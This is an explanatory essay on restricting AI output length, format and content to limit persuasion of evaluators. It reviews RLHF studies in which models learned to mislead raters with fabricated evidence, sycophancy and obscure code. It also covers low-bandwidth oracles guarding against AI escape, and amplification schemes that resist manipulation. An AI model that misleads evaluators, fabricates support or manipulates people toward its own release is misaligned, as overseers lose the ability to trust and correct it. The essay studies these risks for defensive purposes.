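# Restricting the length, format and content of AI outputs to limit persuasion of human evaluators

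## How presentation sways evaluators, and what output restrictions are meant to change

Paid raters compare a language model's answers during training, and users later decide which answers to act on. Both groups judge an answer together with its presentation, which includes its length, layout and tone and the quotations and reasons around it. Good presentation can win approval for a wrong answer, and training a model on approval can make it better at winning approval this way. An output restriction is any rule that limits what the evaluator, the person who judges the output, sees of it. The rule might allow only fifty words, a choice from a list, or an answer without an argument. This leaves a model less material to persuade with, whether it is misleading or honest.

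### From ratings to a policy

The worry centres on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) associates RLHF more than any other tool with rapid progress in post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on web text. Evaluators compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate model, called the reward model, learns to predict their picks by scoring each answer. The developer then adjusts the language model, called the policy, so that its answers score higher.

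Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write these steps out. In the usual version, the reward model r fits the evaluators' choices with

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)),

where x is the prompt, y and y′ are the two answers, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If people prefer one answer to another 73% of the time, the two should end up one point apart. The policy then maximizes reward while paying a penalty for straying from the starting model, and the ideal solution is

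π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · e^(β r(x, y)).

Here β measures how hard the developer optimizes. An extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 148 at β = 5.

Neither formula has a term for truth, which can affect the result only through r, and r reflects only what evaluators preferred. Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes any trait of an answer more common exactly when the trait is positively correlated, under the starting model, with the weight e^(βr). The trait could be correctness, a numbered list, or agreement with the user's mistake. To measure how often reward models favour such agreement, they took factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer, and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.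 Picking the best-scoring of several samples then made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, so optimising for evaluators' preferences also favours the truth where evaluators prefer it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this happening in a deployed product. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Offline tests looked good and trial users liked the model, but OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release.

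### The founding experiment, 2024

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether RLHF could teach a model to mislead people when nobody intended it. They distinguished three things that the word "reward" tends to conflate: whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and how an automated proxy for that person scores it during training. Training optimizes only the proxy's score, but if the proxy has the same weaknesses as the person, a model that learns to exploit them should also mislead the person.

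They tested this on two tasks with known answers. QuALITY is a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with access to the passage. One version of the training used a reward model fitted to human judgments of such arguments, and another used a general reward model fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. APPS is a set of programming problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to evaluate each program and could run their own tests. A pilot had shown that such evaluators write about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

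Evaluators judged 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an output came from before or after RLHF. Correctness barely moved. The evaluators' judgments did:

| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
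| APPS | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column shows the false positive rate, which rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 on APPS. On programs, evaluators spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540 before) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness does not explain the increase.

In prose, the untrained model's arguments for a wrong answer often revealed that it was wrong. They would start by supporting one option and finish by supporting the other, or cite irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were coherent, their fallacies were subtler, and the invented evidence looked real. One evaluator responded to fabricated figures by writing, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." In code, the trained model used fewer helper functions and more tangled control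 flow, so evaluators stopped trying to follow the logic and relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs tended to pass. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The trained model also made fewer of the out-of-bounds errors that reviewers look for first.

In a control run, Wen and colleagues rewarded only correctness. Correctness rose, and false positives grew far less than in the main run. On QuALITY, the explanations became generally unconvincing because the training didn't reward them, and this pushed evaluators towards "unsure".

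### What later work confirmed and disputed

The policies in that study had about seven billion parameters and were built on Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, so its percentages describe older models. It is disputed whether they were ever typical of RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the QuALITY reward models were never given the story. The policy was given a version that, by GPT-4o's estimate, was too short to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases. Under those conditions, a policy can learn to sound right but not much else. They reran one setting with the full story, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and prompts that put reasoning before the answer, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy fell back to around chance,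 though the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Wen and colleagues say the missing information was part of the design, because information is also missing in real evaluation.

Chandna and colleagues give good reason to doubt that RLHF misleads people at these rates when the reward model can check the source. Their critique does not challenge the human data, which they did not try to replicate. In that data, people who had the passage in front of them accepted up to 70% of the wrong answers from a policy that had learned to sound right. Defences against persuasion have to account for such a policy, even if ordinary training rarely produces one.

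On APPS, training cut off every program at 384 tokens, and Chandna and colleagues suspect that this pushed the policy towards dense code that people find hard to read. If so, an accidental length limit made outputs harder to judge.

Other experiments, in settings where the evaluator cannot see the facts, had results similar to Wen and colleagues'. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on immediate satisfaction, using a language model in place of human raters, and then ran a study with 200 people. Customers of the assistant trained this way rated it 3.74 out of 5 at first and 2.65 once they learned whether the product met their requirement. Their average utility was −0.16, on a scale where buying nothing counts as zero. *Machine Bullshit*, by the same group (2025), reports that after RLHF the assistant asserted a desired feature more often, rising from 20.9%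 to 84.5% of cases where it had no information and from 11.8% to 67.9% of cases where its information showed the feature was missing. Probes of the model's beliefs suggested that it had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it. Both papers study the same assistants, so their results are not independent.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, rewarded models only for shifting a juror's beliefs about historical criminal trials. With a sceptical juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The juror was a model, so the result shows what optimizing for persuasion leads to, but not how people would respond.

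### Four kinds of restriction, and where they act

Some restrictions limit bandwidth, which is how much the model can convey to the evaluator, by capping its words, bits or turns. Others limit form by making the model pick from fixed options or fill in a template. Limits on content ban material such as rhetoric, explanations, or words outside an approved vocabulary. Limits on interaction let the evaluator lead by asking questions, and the model may only answer them.

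Content is harder to define than length or format. *Machine Bullshit* distinguishes empty rhetoric (flowery language with no substance), weasel words (such as "many experts say"), unverified claims, and paltering (using literally true statements to mislead). A word list can catch some weasel words, but it will not catch paltering, and neither will a fact-checker who looks at each sentence by itself.

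A developer can apply a restriction in the prompt, in the decoder, in the training reward, or in a filter between the model and the evaluator. A prompt is quick to change but doesn't guarantee that the model will comply. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt as a stopgap a day before the full rollback. The decoder, the software that picks each next token, can exclude any token that would break the rule. This works much better for limits on length and format, which a program can check, than for a ban on rhetoric. In the formula for π above, it sets the starting probability of every forbidden output to zero, and the probability stays at zero however high the reward is.

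A penalty in the reward is softer, because it lowers r for an output without forbidding it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with users' errors. They note that it depends on a reliable detector of agreement, and that the policy can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Wei and colleagues got their best balance between persuasiveness and honesty by combining prompt guidance on acceptable strategies, a little fine-tuning on clean examples, and penalties for misconduct. A filter cuts or rewrites the model's output before the evaluator sees it. Because a filter doesn't restrict what the model itself writes, it also suits systems that a developer cannot retrain.

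### Exploitability and helpfulness cost

Two quantities make restrictions comparable. False acceptance is an evaluator's approval of a wrong output. The exploitability of a task under restriction C is the highest false acceptance rate that any policy obeying C can reach:

E(C) = max over π obeying C of P(evaluator accepts | output is wrong).

The helpfulness cost is the value that an honest policy loses by obeying C:

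H(C) = V(honest policy, free-form) − V(honest policy under C),

where V is whatever the user needs from the answer, such as accuracy or usable information, and free-form means ordinary prose with no imposed length, template or content rule. A rule that permits no output at all brings exploitability to zero, at the cost of everything the model was for.

Because E is a maximum, an experiment can only give a lower bound on it. The 65.1% on QuALITY is what one small policy achieved after one training run, and a stronger persuader might do better. E also depends on who the evaluator is and how much time they have. Tightening a rule cannot raise exploitability if the evaluator reacts to each remaining output exactly as before, since fewer policies obey the stricter rule. But people may react differently. Someone who gets a bare answer with nothing to examine may rely on trust in the source, which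 can persist despite evidence against it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who had watched an assistant perform badly over four trials recognized that it was often wrong, but it still persuaded them 61% of the time on the final trial.

An invented example shows how the two quantities can conflict. An evaluator has three minutes to determine from a forty-page lease whether the tenant may move out on 31 March. Clause 9 requires sixty days' written notice. The tenant gave notice on 14 February, forty-five days ahead, so the right answer is no.

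| Rule | A misleading policy writes | An honest policy writes |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form | "Yes. Any experienced letting agent would confirm it. Clause 9 lets the tenant leave on written notice, the tenant gave written notice on 14 February, and the law protects tenants who act in good faith." | "No. Clause 9 requires sixty days' written notice and the tenant gave forty-five. The landlord can agree to waive the rest." |
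| No rhetoric | "Yes. Clause 9 lets the tenant leave on written notice. The tenant gave written notice on 14 February." | The same as above |
| Ten words | "Yes: clause 9 allows it, and the tenant gave notice." | "No: clause 9 requires sixty days' notice; tenant gave forty-five." |
| Yes or no | "Yes." | "No." |

Banning rhetoric removes the letting agent and the good faith from the misleading answer and takes nothing from the honest one. The misleading answer's remaining reasons are literally true but still hide the sixty days. A ten-word limit forces the honest policy to drop the waiver, which may be the most useful part for this tenant. Allowing only a bare yes or no removes the misleading policy's argument, but it also removes the clause number that would have let the evaluator confirm the honest answer in seconds.

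A limit on interaction works differently here, and it helps only an evaluator who thinks to ask the relevant question. If the evaluator asks how many days' notice clause 9 requires, the misleading policy must either give the number or state a falsehood that the evaluator can quickly catch by checking the lease.

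## Answers chosen from a short list: what counting bits can guarantee

The tightest rule in the lease example, a bare yes or no, is the extreme case of an older proposal in AI safety. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes ways to get useful answers from an oracle, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. The oracle might be far more intelligent than its users and might be motivated to manipulate them. Even if it is perfectly confined, a clever enough answer might persuade someone to let it out. The paper's low-bandwidth oracle must therefore pick each answer from a limited list that its users have drawn up in advance.

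### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that at least one of the messages an oracle could conceivably send would lead to its escape, and that the oracle would prefer that message to any other. The list is safe because that message isn't on it. They think escape is highly unlikely if the list contains only "yes" and "no". For more general answers, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones, but they don't say how to make the estimate.

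The design also needs an episodic reward, so that the oracle maximizes only its score for the present answer. An oracle that planned across several answers could send a series that are harmless individually but dangerous together.

Because the answers are so short, the scoring rule has to define much of what the users are asking. Suppose they want to know which of n companies' shares will do best over the next week. They can give the oracle a score of (n − r)/(n − 1), where r is the rank of its pick at the end of the week. The best share scores 1, the worst scores 0, and the third best of eight scores 5/7. Other questions need a comparison. To find out which of many research projects deserves money, the users can fund the oracle's pick and another project drawn at random, then score the oracle by how much better its pick turned out. The users' judgment of the projects can be entirely subjective,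 since a capable enough oracle could predict that judgment too.

In 2019 Armstrong's post *Contest* offered prize money for good questions to ask an oracle. One entry asked for the most serious bug in a program. The possible answers were places in the code paired with types of bug, and experts would search the chosen place and score the oracle by what they found. Another asked for the most overlooked comment on a forum, which judges would rate alongside a few random comments without knowing which one the oracle had chosen. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, two entries shared the prize for this kind of oracle. Wei Dai proposed asking the oracle where police would find evidence of the most serious crime in progress. William_S proposed using the oracle to criticise plans. People would list possible lines of criticism, the oracle would pick one, and they would spend equal time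 on that one and on a random alternative before judging which was more useful.

### The counting bound

Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument relies on someone having vetted the list. Counting gives a weaker guarantee that doesn't require anyone to vet each message. With b bits there are 2^b possible messages. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that each message, if sent, leads to some harm. If a message drawn uniformly at random does harm with average probability h, then

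p₁ + p₂ + … = 2^b × h.

None of these probabilities is negative, so no single one can exceed their sum, and

worst p ≤ 2^b × h.

With three bits and h = 0.0001, the worst of the eight messages does harm with probability at most 0.0008. The probability is that high only if the other seven messages are harmless.

The bound holds even if the system knows much more than its users. For example, message 5 might be dangerous on Monday and message 2 on Tuesday, and only the system can tell. In each situation, the worst message does no more harm than all eight combined, so averaging over situations gives the same limit, provided that h is also an average over situations.

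Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in *New paper* (2015), relies on similar arithmetic. A quantilizer draws at random from, say, the best eighth of a range of ordinary actions, rather than taking the best action it can find. No action becomes more than eight times as likely as it was before, so the expected harm can't grow more than eightfold.

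The guarantee disappears quickly as messages get longer. At about 10 bits per word, which amounts to choosing each word from about a thousand, a 55-word answer carries 550 bits, so there are roughly 4 × 10^165 possible messages. Multiplying by 0.0001 gives an upper bound of about 4 × 10^161 on the probability, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. At this value of h, the bound stops being informative after 13 bits, which is little more than one word. A 55-word answer may still be safe, but counting alone can't establish that, so any case for a 55-word limit has to rest on how people actually respond to short answers.

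Repeated questions also count toward the bit allowance, so twenty three-bit answers use 60 bits. If the answers can do harm in combination, the relevant number of messages is 2^60, about a billion billion, and the bound is useless again. If each answer can do harm only on its own, the risks add up to at most 20 × 0.0008 = 0.016. This calculation requires that a random next answer do harm with an average probability of at most 0.0001, whatever answers came before it.

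Armstrong and O'Rourke describe how this could go wrong. Suppose users trust any message of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. This is safe if they can check the first half and settle its reward before asking for the second. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. Showing each half to a different person, who sees only that small piece of the task, might also be safe, as long as nobody later combines the halves.

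### What the bound leaves out

The bound is only useful for harms that a random message would rarely cause, and wrong answers are not rare. A random answer to a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time, so h = 0.5 and the bound on the worst answer is 2 × 0.5 = 1. With eight options and one right answer, a random pick is wrong seven times in eight and the bound is 7. A bound of 1 or more on a probability rules nothing out. One bit is enough to give a false answer, and an evaluator who defers to the system will accept every wrong answer it gives, so exploitability under a yes-or-no rule can be 100%. The short list was meant to stop an oracle from persuading people to release it, and the bound is reassuring for that purpose, but it offers no protection against the more ordinary problem of people approving wrong answers.

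The size of h also depends on what people do with the answer. A program of 100,000 lines with four types of bug gives 400,000 possible answers to the bug-finding question, or about 18.6 bits. With that many answers, the bound would guarantee nothing at h = 0.0001, but h is probably much smaller, since little harm is done if an expert reads a random line and finds nothing wrong. A single bit that decides whether a hospital stops a patient's treatment is a smaller message, but almost anyone would worry about it more.

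The relevant value of h is the harm that a random message does to people who believe the system chose it. If they knew that a coin had chosen the message, they would ignore it, and h would be close to zero.

Someone also has to write the list. If the right answer is missing, the system can only pick a wrong one or leave the question blank, and a blank counts as one more message. The easy way to get a good list for a hard question is to ask a model to write it. But if the model writes eight paragraph-long options, their wording may carry far more than three bits to the evaluator, even though the evaluator ends up choosing only one of them.

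Predictions raise a different difficulty, because an answer can make itself true. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an oracle with a lot of freedom in its phrasing may phrase its answer so that it becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. An oracle restricted to a fixed list can't choose its phrasing, but it still chooses which outcome to name. If investors buy whichever share it names, the share may rise for that reason alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated fictional companies whose profits came to 70% of what they would otherwise have been plus 60% of the published prediction. A company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 if the oracle predicts 6. An oracle scored on accuracy after publication would do best to predict 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That prediction would be accurate but useless to anyone who wanted to know how the company was doing. Their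 other design, the counterfactual oracle, avoids this because it is rewarded only on the rare occasions when nobody reads the answer.

For a low-bandwidth oracle, they recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it. Many of the most useful questions don't meet this condition. In one contest entry, the oracle would choose the best course of action from a list and later be scored on how judges rated the consequences. A commenter replied that if one option would stop a hostile AI from arising, and another would let it win and give the oracle a perfect score, the oracle would recommend the second. The list in that case might contain only two short, innocent-looking options.

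### Checking a bare answer

Suppose an evaluator asks which of two options is right and the system replies "B". The reply is evidence for B only to the extent that the system gives it more often when B is right than when B is wrong. If the options start out equally likely and the system is right 90% of the time on either one, the evaluator should now be 90% confident. If training has taught the system that evaluators like B, it will say "B" either way, and the evaluator should stay at 50%. Since the reply looks the same in both cases, the evaluator needs other evidence to justify accepting it, such as the system's record on questions with known answers, the way events turn out, or something the evaluator can check now. The oracle questions above all come with evidence of this kind, since the police search the address and the experts read the code.

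An evaluator can usually check some things but not everything. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, studied a listener in this position. A speaker wants the listener to say yes regardless of the facts. The right answer depends on two facts that the speaker knows, but the listener has time to check only one. For example, an employer might want to hire people who did well on average in their last two jobs, but have time to interview only one former manager. Glazer and Rubinstein asked what rule the listener should announce in advance to make the fewest mistakes.

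In Glazer and Rubinstein's first example, performance in each of two jobs is a number between 0 and 1, all combinations are equally likely, and the employer should hire if the numbers add up to at least 1. The table compares three rules, and its first two columns follow from the areas in that example.

| Employer's rule | Unsuitable applicants hired | Suitable applicants refused | Mistakes overall |
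|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the applicant; check the first job and hire if it scores at least 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Ask for both scores, check one at random, hire if it matches a claim that adds up to 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Let the applicant choose which job to check; hire if it scores at least 2/3 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 1/6 |

No rule can bring the employer's error rate below 1/6 here. Under the best rule, the applicant says only which manager to call, and the employer makes a third fewer mistakes than when ignoring the applicant. Asking for a full account of both jobs and checking part of it at random does no better overall than not listening, and it doubles the share of unsuitable applicants who get in. These applicants tell the truth about their better job, lie about the other, and escape detection half the time.

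The proof that 1/6 is the limit uses what Glazer and Rubinstein call the L-principle. Take three applicants, one who did well in both jobs and two who each did well in only one of them, where the employer wants only the applicant who did well in both. Each of the others can tell the same story as the good applicant, and a call to the manager from the job they did well in will confirm it. However the employer responds to that story, the probability of rejecting the good applicant and the probabilities of accepting each of the others add up to at least 1. This holds for any set of messages, so letting the applicant say more can't get the employer past the limit, though more time for checking could.

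The shortest message is not always best. In another of their examples, a judge should release a suspect if two witnesses contradict each other, but can question only one of them. If each testimony could take any of ten forms, and every pair is equally likely, any rule without a random element gets at least 9% of cases wrong. Making the lawyer state both testimonies and then questioning one witness at random reduces this to 5%. The judge can't tell from one testimony alone whether the two conflict. The longer message helps because a lawyer whose witnesses agree has to misreport one of them, and the random check catches this half the time.

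### Fewer messages than facts

In Glazer and Rubinstein's model the listener sets the rules, but in the other line of work that bears on short lists, the persuader decides how to use the available messages. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2019) limits the number of messages a sender can use. The sender decides in advance which message to send in which circumstances, and the listener knows this policy and draws the correct conclusions from it.

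An extra message never hurts the sender, and Aybas and Turkel prove that going from k messages to k + 1 raises its best achievable payoff by at most a fraction 2/(k − 1), on a scale where its worst payoff is zero. Going from two messages to three can therefore at most triple the payoff, and going from eight to nine can raise it by at most 29%. This limit falls as messages are added, but the actual gain can be larger for one message than for the one before it. If this result carries over to AI systems at all, cutting a list from nine options to eight would reduce a persuader's payoff by at most 22%, and a larger reduction would need a shorter list.

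The effect on the listener is less predictable. In one of their numerical cases, the listener has a safe default and three risky actions, each right in one of three situations. Suppose the listener is a patient who has one of three diseases, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The right treatment is worth 0.25 to the patient, a wrong one is worth −1, and waiting is worth 0, so the patient accepts a treatment only when at least 80% sure it is right. The doctor gets paid for any treatment.

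With three messages, the doctor can name the disease truthfully every time. The patient always accepts treatment, the doctor always gets paid, and the patient gains 0.25. With two messages, the doctor's best strategy is to use one for "treat the common disease" and the other for "wait". The doctor sends the first message whenever the patient has the common disease and in a quarter of the other cases, the highest rate at which the patient will still accept treatment. The patient is then treated 62.5% of the time, a fifth of those treatments are wrong, and the patient's average gain is zero, so both do worse than with three messages.

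An advertising example in a later version of the paper, by Aybas and Turkel (2024), shows the opposite. An online advertiser knows whether each customer is a bad match for a product (65% of them), a weak match (10%) or a strong one (25%), and wants all of them to click or buy. With three advertisements, it aims one at weak matches and one at strong matches, and adds bad matches to each audience until they make up a third of it. Of all customers, 52.5% respond, including 17.5% who are bad matches and shouldn't. With only two advertisements, the advertiser puts the weak and strong matches into one audience and can add far fewer bad matches. Then 37.5% of all customers respond, including 2.5% who are bad matches. On the payoffs that Aybas and Turkel assign, the average customer's benefit rises from 43.75 to 56.25.

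The result depends on those payoffs, which make it valuable for customers to learn that a product suits them at least somewhat. A shorter list never helps a listener who wants the same thing as the sender. When their interests differ, whether it helps depends on which distinctions the sender drops with fewer messages available. The doctor stopped distinguishing between diseases that needed different treatments, while the advertiser grouped weak matches with strong ones, a distinction that mattered less to the customer than keeping the bad matches out.

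Both examples also assume a listener who knows the sender's policy and discounts every message accordingly. Evaluators of AI answers rarely know what a policy has learned to do, and the people in the experiment by Wen and colleagues did not discount enough. With such people, a persuader could apply a favorable label to more cases than these models predict. Credit ratings, which Aybas and Turkel offer as a real case of coarse communication, suggest how large the excess can be. They cite work by Griffin and Tang on 916 collateralized debt obligations, bundles of debt that agencies graded on a short scale with AAA at the top. Under one agency's own model, 63.4% of the average deal qualified for AAA, but the agency gave that grade to 75.5%. Of the AAA portions of deals issued before April 2007, 1.3% met the agency's published default standard for that grade.

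## Splitting a task so that each person sees only a small piece

A short list limits what a system can say and leaves out many useful questions. Another way to keep messages small is to limit how much any one person reads, while letting the full material be as long as necessary. The idea comes from work on iterated amplification, a training scheme proposed by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A person, called the overseer, answers a hard question by dividing it among AI assistants and combining their replies. A new model learns to imitate the whole team, copies of that model become the next assistants, and the cycle repeats.

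William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, noticed that people discussing the scheme had two different overseers in mind. A high-bandwidth overseer gets a whole task and has between fifteen minutes and a day to read as much of it as possible. A low-bandwidth overseer may read only short messages from a fixed, finite set. This limit applies to both the original question and the assistants' replies. The overseer can pass on anything longer but cannot read it.

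### One question, taken apart

The invented lease from earlier shows how a task might be split. The question is whether a tenant who gave notice on 14 February may leave on 31 March.

| Person | Reads | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "May the tenant under lease A leave on date B?" | Asks how much notice A requires, and how much the tenant gave |
| 2 | "How much notice does lease A require?" | Sends each clause of A, unread, to a different person |
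| 3 | Clause 9 | "Sixty days" |
| 4 | "How many days from 14 February to 31 March?" | "Forty-five" |
| 1 | "Required: sixty. Given: forty-five." | "No" |

If clause 9 is too long for one person, person 3 has to split it again. No one reads all forty pages, and no one sees the whole of a paragraph about experienced letting agents and good faith. But if clause 31 shortens the notice period for tenants who lose their jobs, person 3 can't know that, and the group gets the right answer only if person 2 thinks to ask about exceptions.

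### Why small pieces might be safer

*Universality and security amplification* (Christiano, 2018) distinguishes two ways a team might fail. First, a member might behave badly by chance, say on one day in a million, and a large team can outvote that member. Second, someone might encounter a clever argument for sabotaging the work. This is worse, because an argument that convinces one copy of a person will convince ten. Christiano defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes someone stop cooperating. Security amplification means combining people into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

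The argument needs a measure of how complicated a question is. Christiano imagines choosing questions at random by a mixture of ordinary strategies, and defines the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q),

where μ(Q) is the probability of choosing Q. Strange, contrived questions have high complexity. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and k₀ the level at which questions become too simple to split further. If k₀ is below k_A, and splitting always makes a question simpler, then the group can break any dangerous question into pieces that are all below k_A and therefore safe. An attack on the group has to be more complicated than an attack on an individual. Christiano hopes to repeat the step, building groups out of groups, until no feasible attack remains.

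Whether splitting simplifies a question depends on how much each piece reveals about the original question. "When did this happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu, so a random process will produce it more often than either, which makes it simpler by Christiano's definition. He calculates that if each question splits into sixteen pieces, a piece must leave out about five bits of the original to be simpler. This means that no single parent question should account for more than about one in 32 of the ways the piece could arise. He is sure that a better definition of complexity will replace this one.

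Christiano feels fairly safe when each piece is one of 10⁸ possible questions, unsafe at 10³⁰, and unsure in between. Saunders converts that range to two to seven words from a vocabulary of 10,000, or 6 to 24 pixels of a coarse greyscale image. He also gives 10 to 38 words of typical English, but that implies under three bits a word, which seems too low. Even 10⁸ questions amount to 27 bits, well past the point where the counting bound stopped giving a useful guarantee in the earlier example, so the assurance has to come from inspecting the questions.

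Christiano thinks inspection is feasible. Someone who generates a question every thirty seconds, forty hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce two million. He guesses, without having run such a search, that people looking for attacks would find them ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling would, so ten people could match 10⁸ random draws in a year. Even that many random draws can miss rare questions. A question with a one-in-10⁸ chance of coming up on each draw has a 37% chance of never appearing.

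Saunders points out that because the set of possible messages is finite, someone could record the overseer's response to each one in advance and replace the overseer with the resulting table. Designers could examine the table or write rules to fill it in. But this also means a low-bandwidth overseer can accomplish only what an enormous number of table lookups could.

### How an attack can still travel

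In a team of high-bandwidth overseers, one corrupted member can pass the corrupting text to the next, and a larger team has more members who might succumb. Short messages make this much harder, but a group of well-behaved people can still behave badly as a whole. In Christiano's example, one person answers "What does the user want?" and another takes the result and answers "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions sound harmless, but the description of the user's values will contain errors, and the plan that scores best on a faulty description may include stopping the user from correcting it.

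In the discussion under Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Christiano proposes asking what to do given a best guess about the user's values. Someone answering that question should notice that disabling a "meddlesome human" is a bad step. This only works if the people know which questions are dangerous to ask, and Christiano admits that being sensible isn't enough. He also worries that a large group will favour whatever patterns of reasoning spread best through it, and that some of those patterns could steer the group towards goals nobody chose.

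As with the short list, the security argument doesn't cover ordinary wrong answers. If person 3 mistakenly answers "thirty days" to the question about clause 9, the group will tell the tenant to leave even if everyone else does their part perfectly.

### Knowledge that people use only on whole tasks

Wei Dai's main objection uses the example of translation. Someone who speaks French and English well may be able to use that knowledge only by reading a whole sentence and seeing what comes to mind. Splitting the sentence into pieces would make the knowledge unusable. Christiano accepts this and proposes to keep splitting anyway. He expects that the group may eventually know no French and be able to suggest only a dictionary. He calls a person in this position an "impoverished overseer", who can respond to only the billion most common questions. The group would have to make up for the lost knowledge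 by learning to use outside sources, including human translators.

Dai replies that the group would lose more than its knowledge of French. People who know a language only shallowly often fail to notice that a sentence is ambiguous, so a group working on fragments would take requests too literally. Predicting what a user would object to also requires knowledge of people that nobody can fully put into words. Consulting outside experts brings back the original problem, because a long document might corrupt an expert who reads all of it, and an expert who reads only fragments can't supply the missing judgment.

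Christiano called this objection "reasonable but not decisive". Dai had imagined an assistant that, when asked to make money, hacks into the user's bank because it doesn't know the user would mind. Christiano regards that as incompetence, which he thinks is probably avoidable and leaves the user able to correct the system. The scheme has to rule out an assistant that hides the hack because it expects to be corrected. Dai also asked why the procedures shouldn't be programmed into a computer if people are to act as "human transistors" who follow them explicitly. Christiano answered that even people reading very short inputs can express much more than hand-written code. More importantly, the procedure might be far too slow to run directly, and amplification could train a model to approximate it fast enough to compete with ordinary reinforcement learning.

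That is a hope about competitiveness, and it depends on whether enough impoverished overseers working together could become arbitrarily capable or would get stuck, which Christiano leaves open. His most concrete evidence, which Saunders quotes, is a game in which two debaters argue over what an image shows. One says it is a cat because it has pointy ears, then defends the claim about the ears by describing two lines that meet at 60 degrees, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily, and that amplification could therefore classify images. Three rounds among enthusiasts is weak evidence, and Saunders, who had previously pictured a high-bandwidth overseer, became more nervous about the whole approach.

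### Judging one step of an argument

The research organisation Ought tested part of this approach without any AI in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), using film reviews by Roger Ebert. An Ought employee read a review, wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false, and built the best case for it from quotations and intermediate claims. Someone else who had read the review chose quotations that undermined each step. Evaluators then saw one step at a time and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the support shown. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if all its steps passed.

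The analysis covers 2,722 judgments on 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false. Evaluators who saw a claim without any argument did no better than chance. With two levels of argument and the most favourable cut-offs, which Ought chose after seeing the data, evaluators collectively accepted only one false claim but rejected 14 true ones, for an accuracy of 69%. Under another rule, which passed a step if the 25th-percentile estimate was above 50%, they accepted nine of the 25 false claims and rejected twelve of the 24 true ones, not much better than chance. People disagreed widely about the same step, and their average estimates mostly exceeded 50% even for false claims. Adding a second level of argument made no clear difference.

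In eight of the nine false acceptances, evaluators overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a critic was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The supporting points established that the film was political and that the critic was excited to see it spread. None of them established that the critic was excited because of the politics, and in fact the critic cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The rebutter could use only quotations, which could not show that evidence was missing.

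Another false claim was that a film's characters were high-school activists, with the words "kids" and "brats" quoted as evidence. The review showed that they were older (one was a college graduate), but the evidence was scattered through about 5,000 characters of text and the rebuttal was limited to 200. In this case the limit hurt the honest side more, because the context needed to correct the short, misleading quotation was too long to fit.

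Ought's results probably make the method look better than it is in one respect, since the same staff wrote the claims and the arguments and picked claims that suited a two-level case. The false arguments were also written by people doing their best, not produced by a training process that searches for whatever evaluators will accept. And a step could contain several hundred characters, far more than Christiano's two to seven words. So the experiment measures how much splitting a task reduces accuracy, but gives very little evidence about whether it protects people from an attack.

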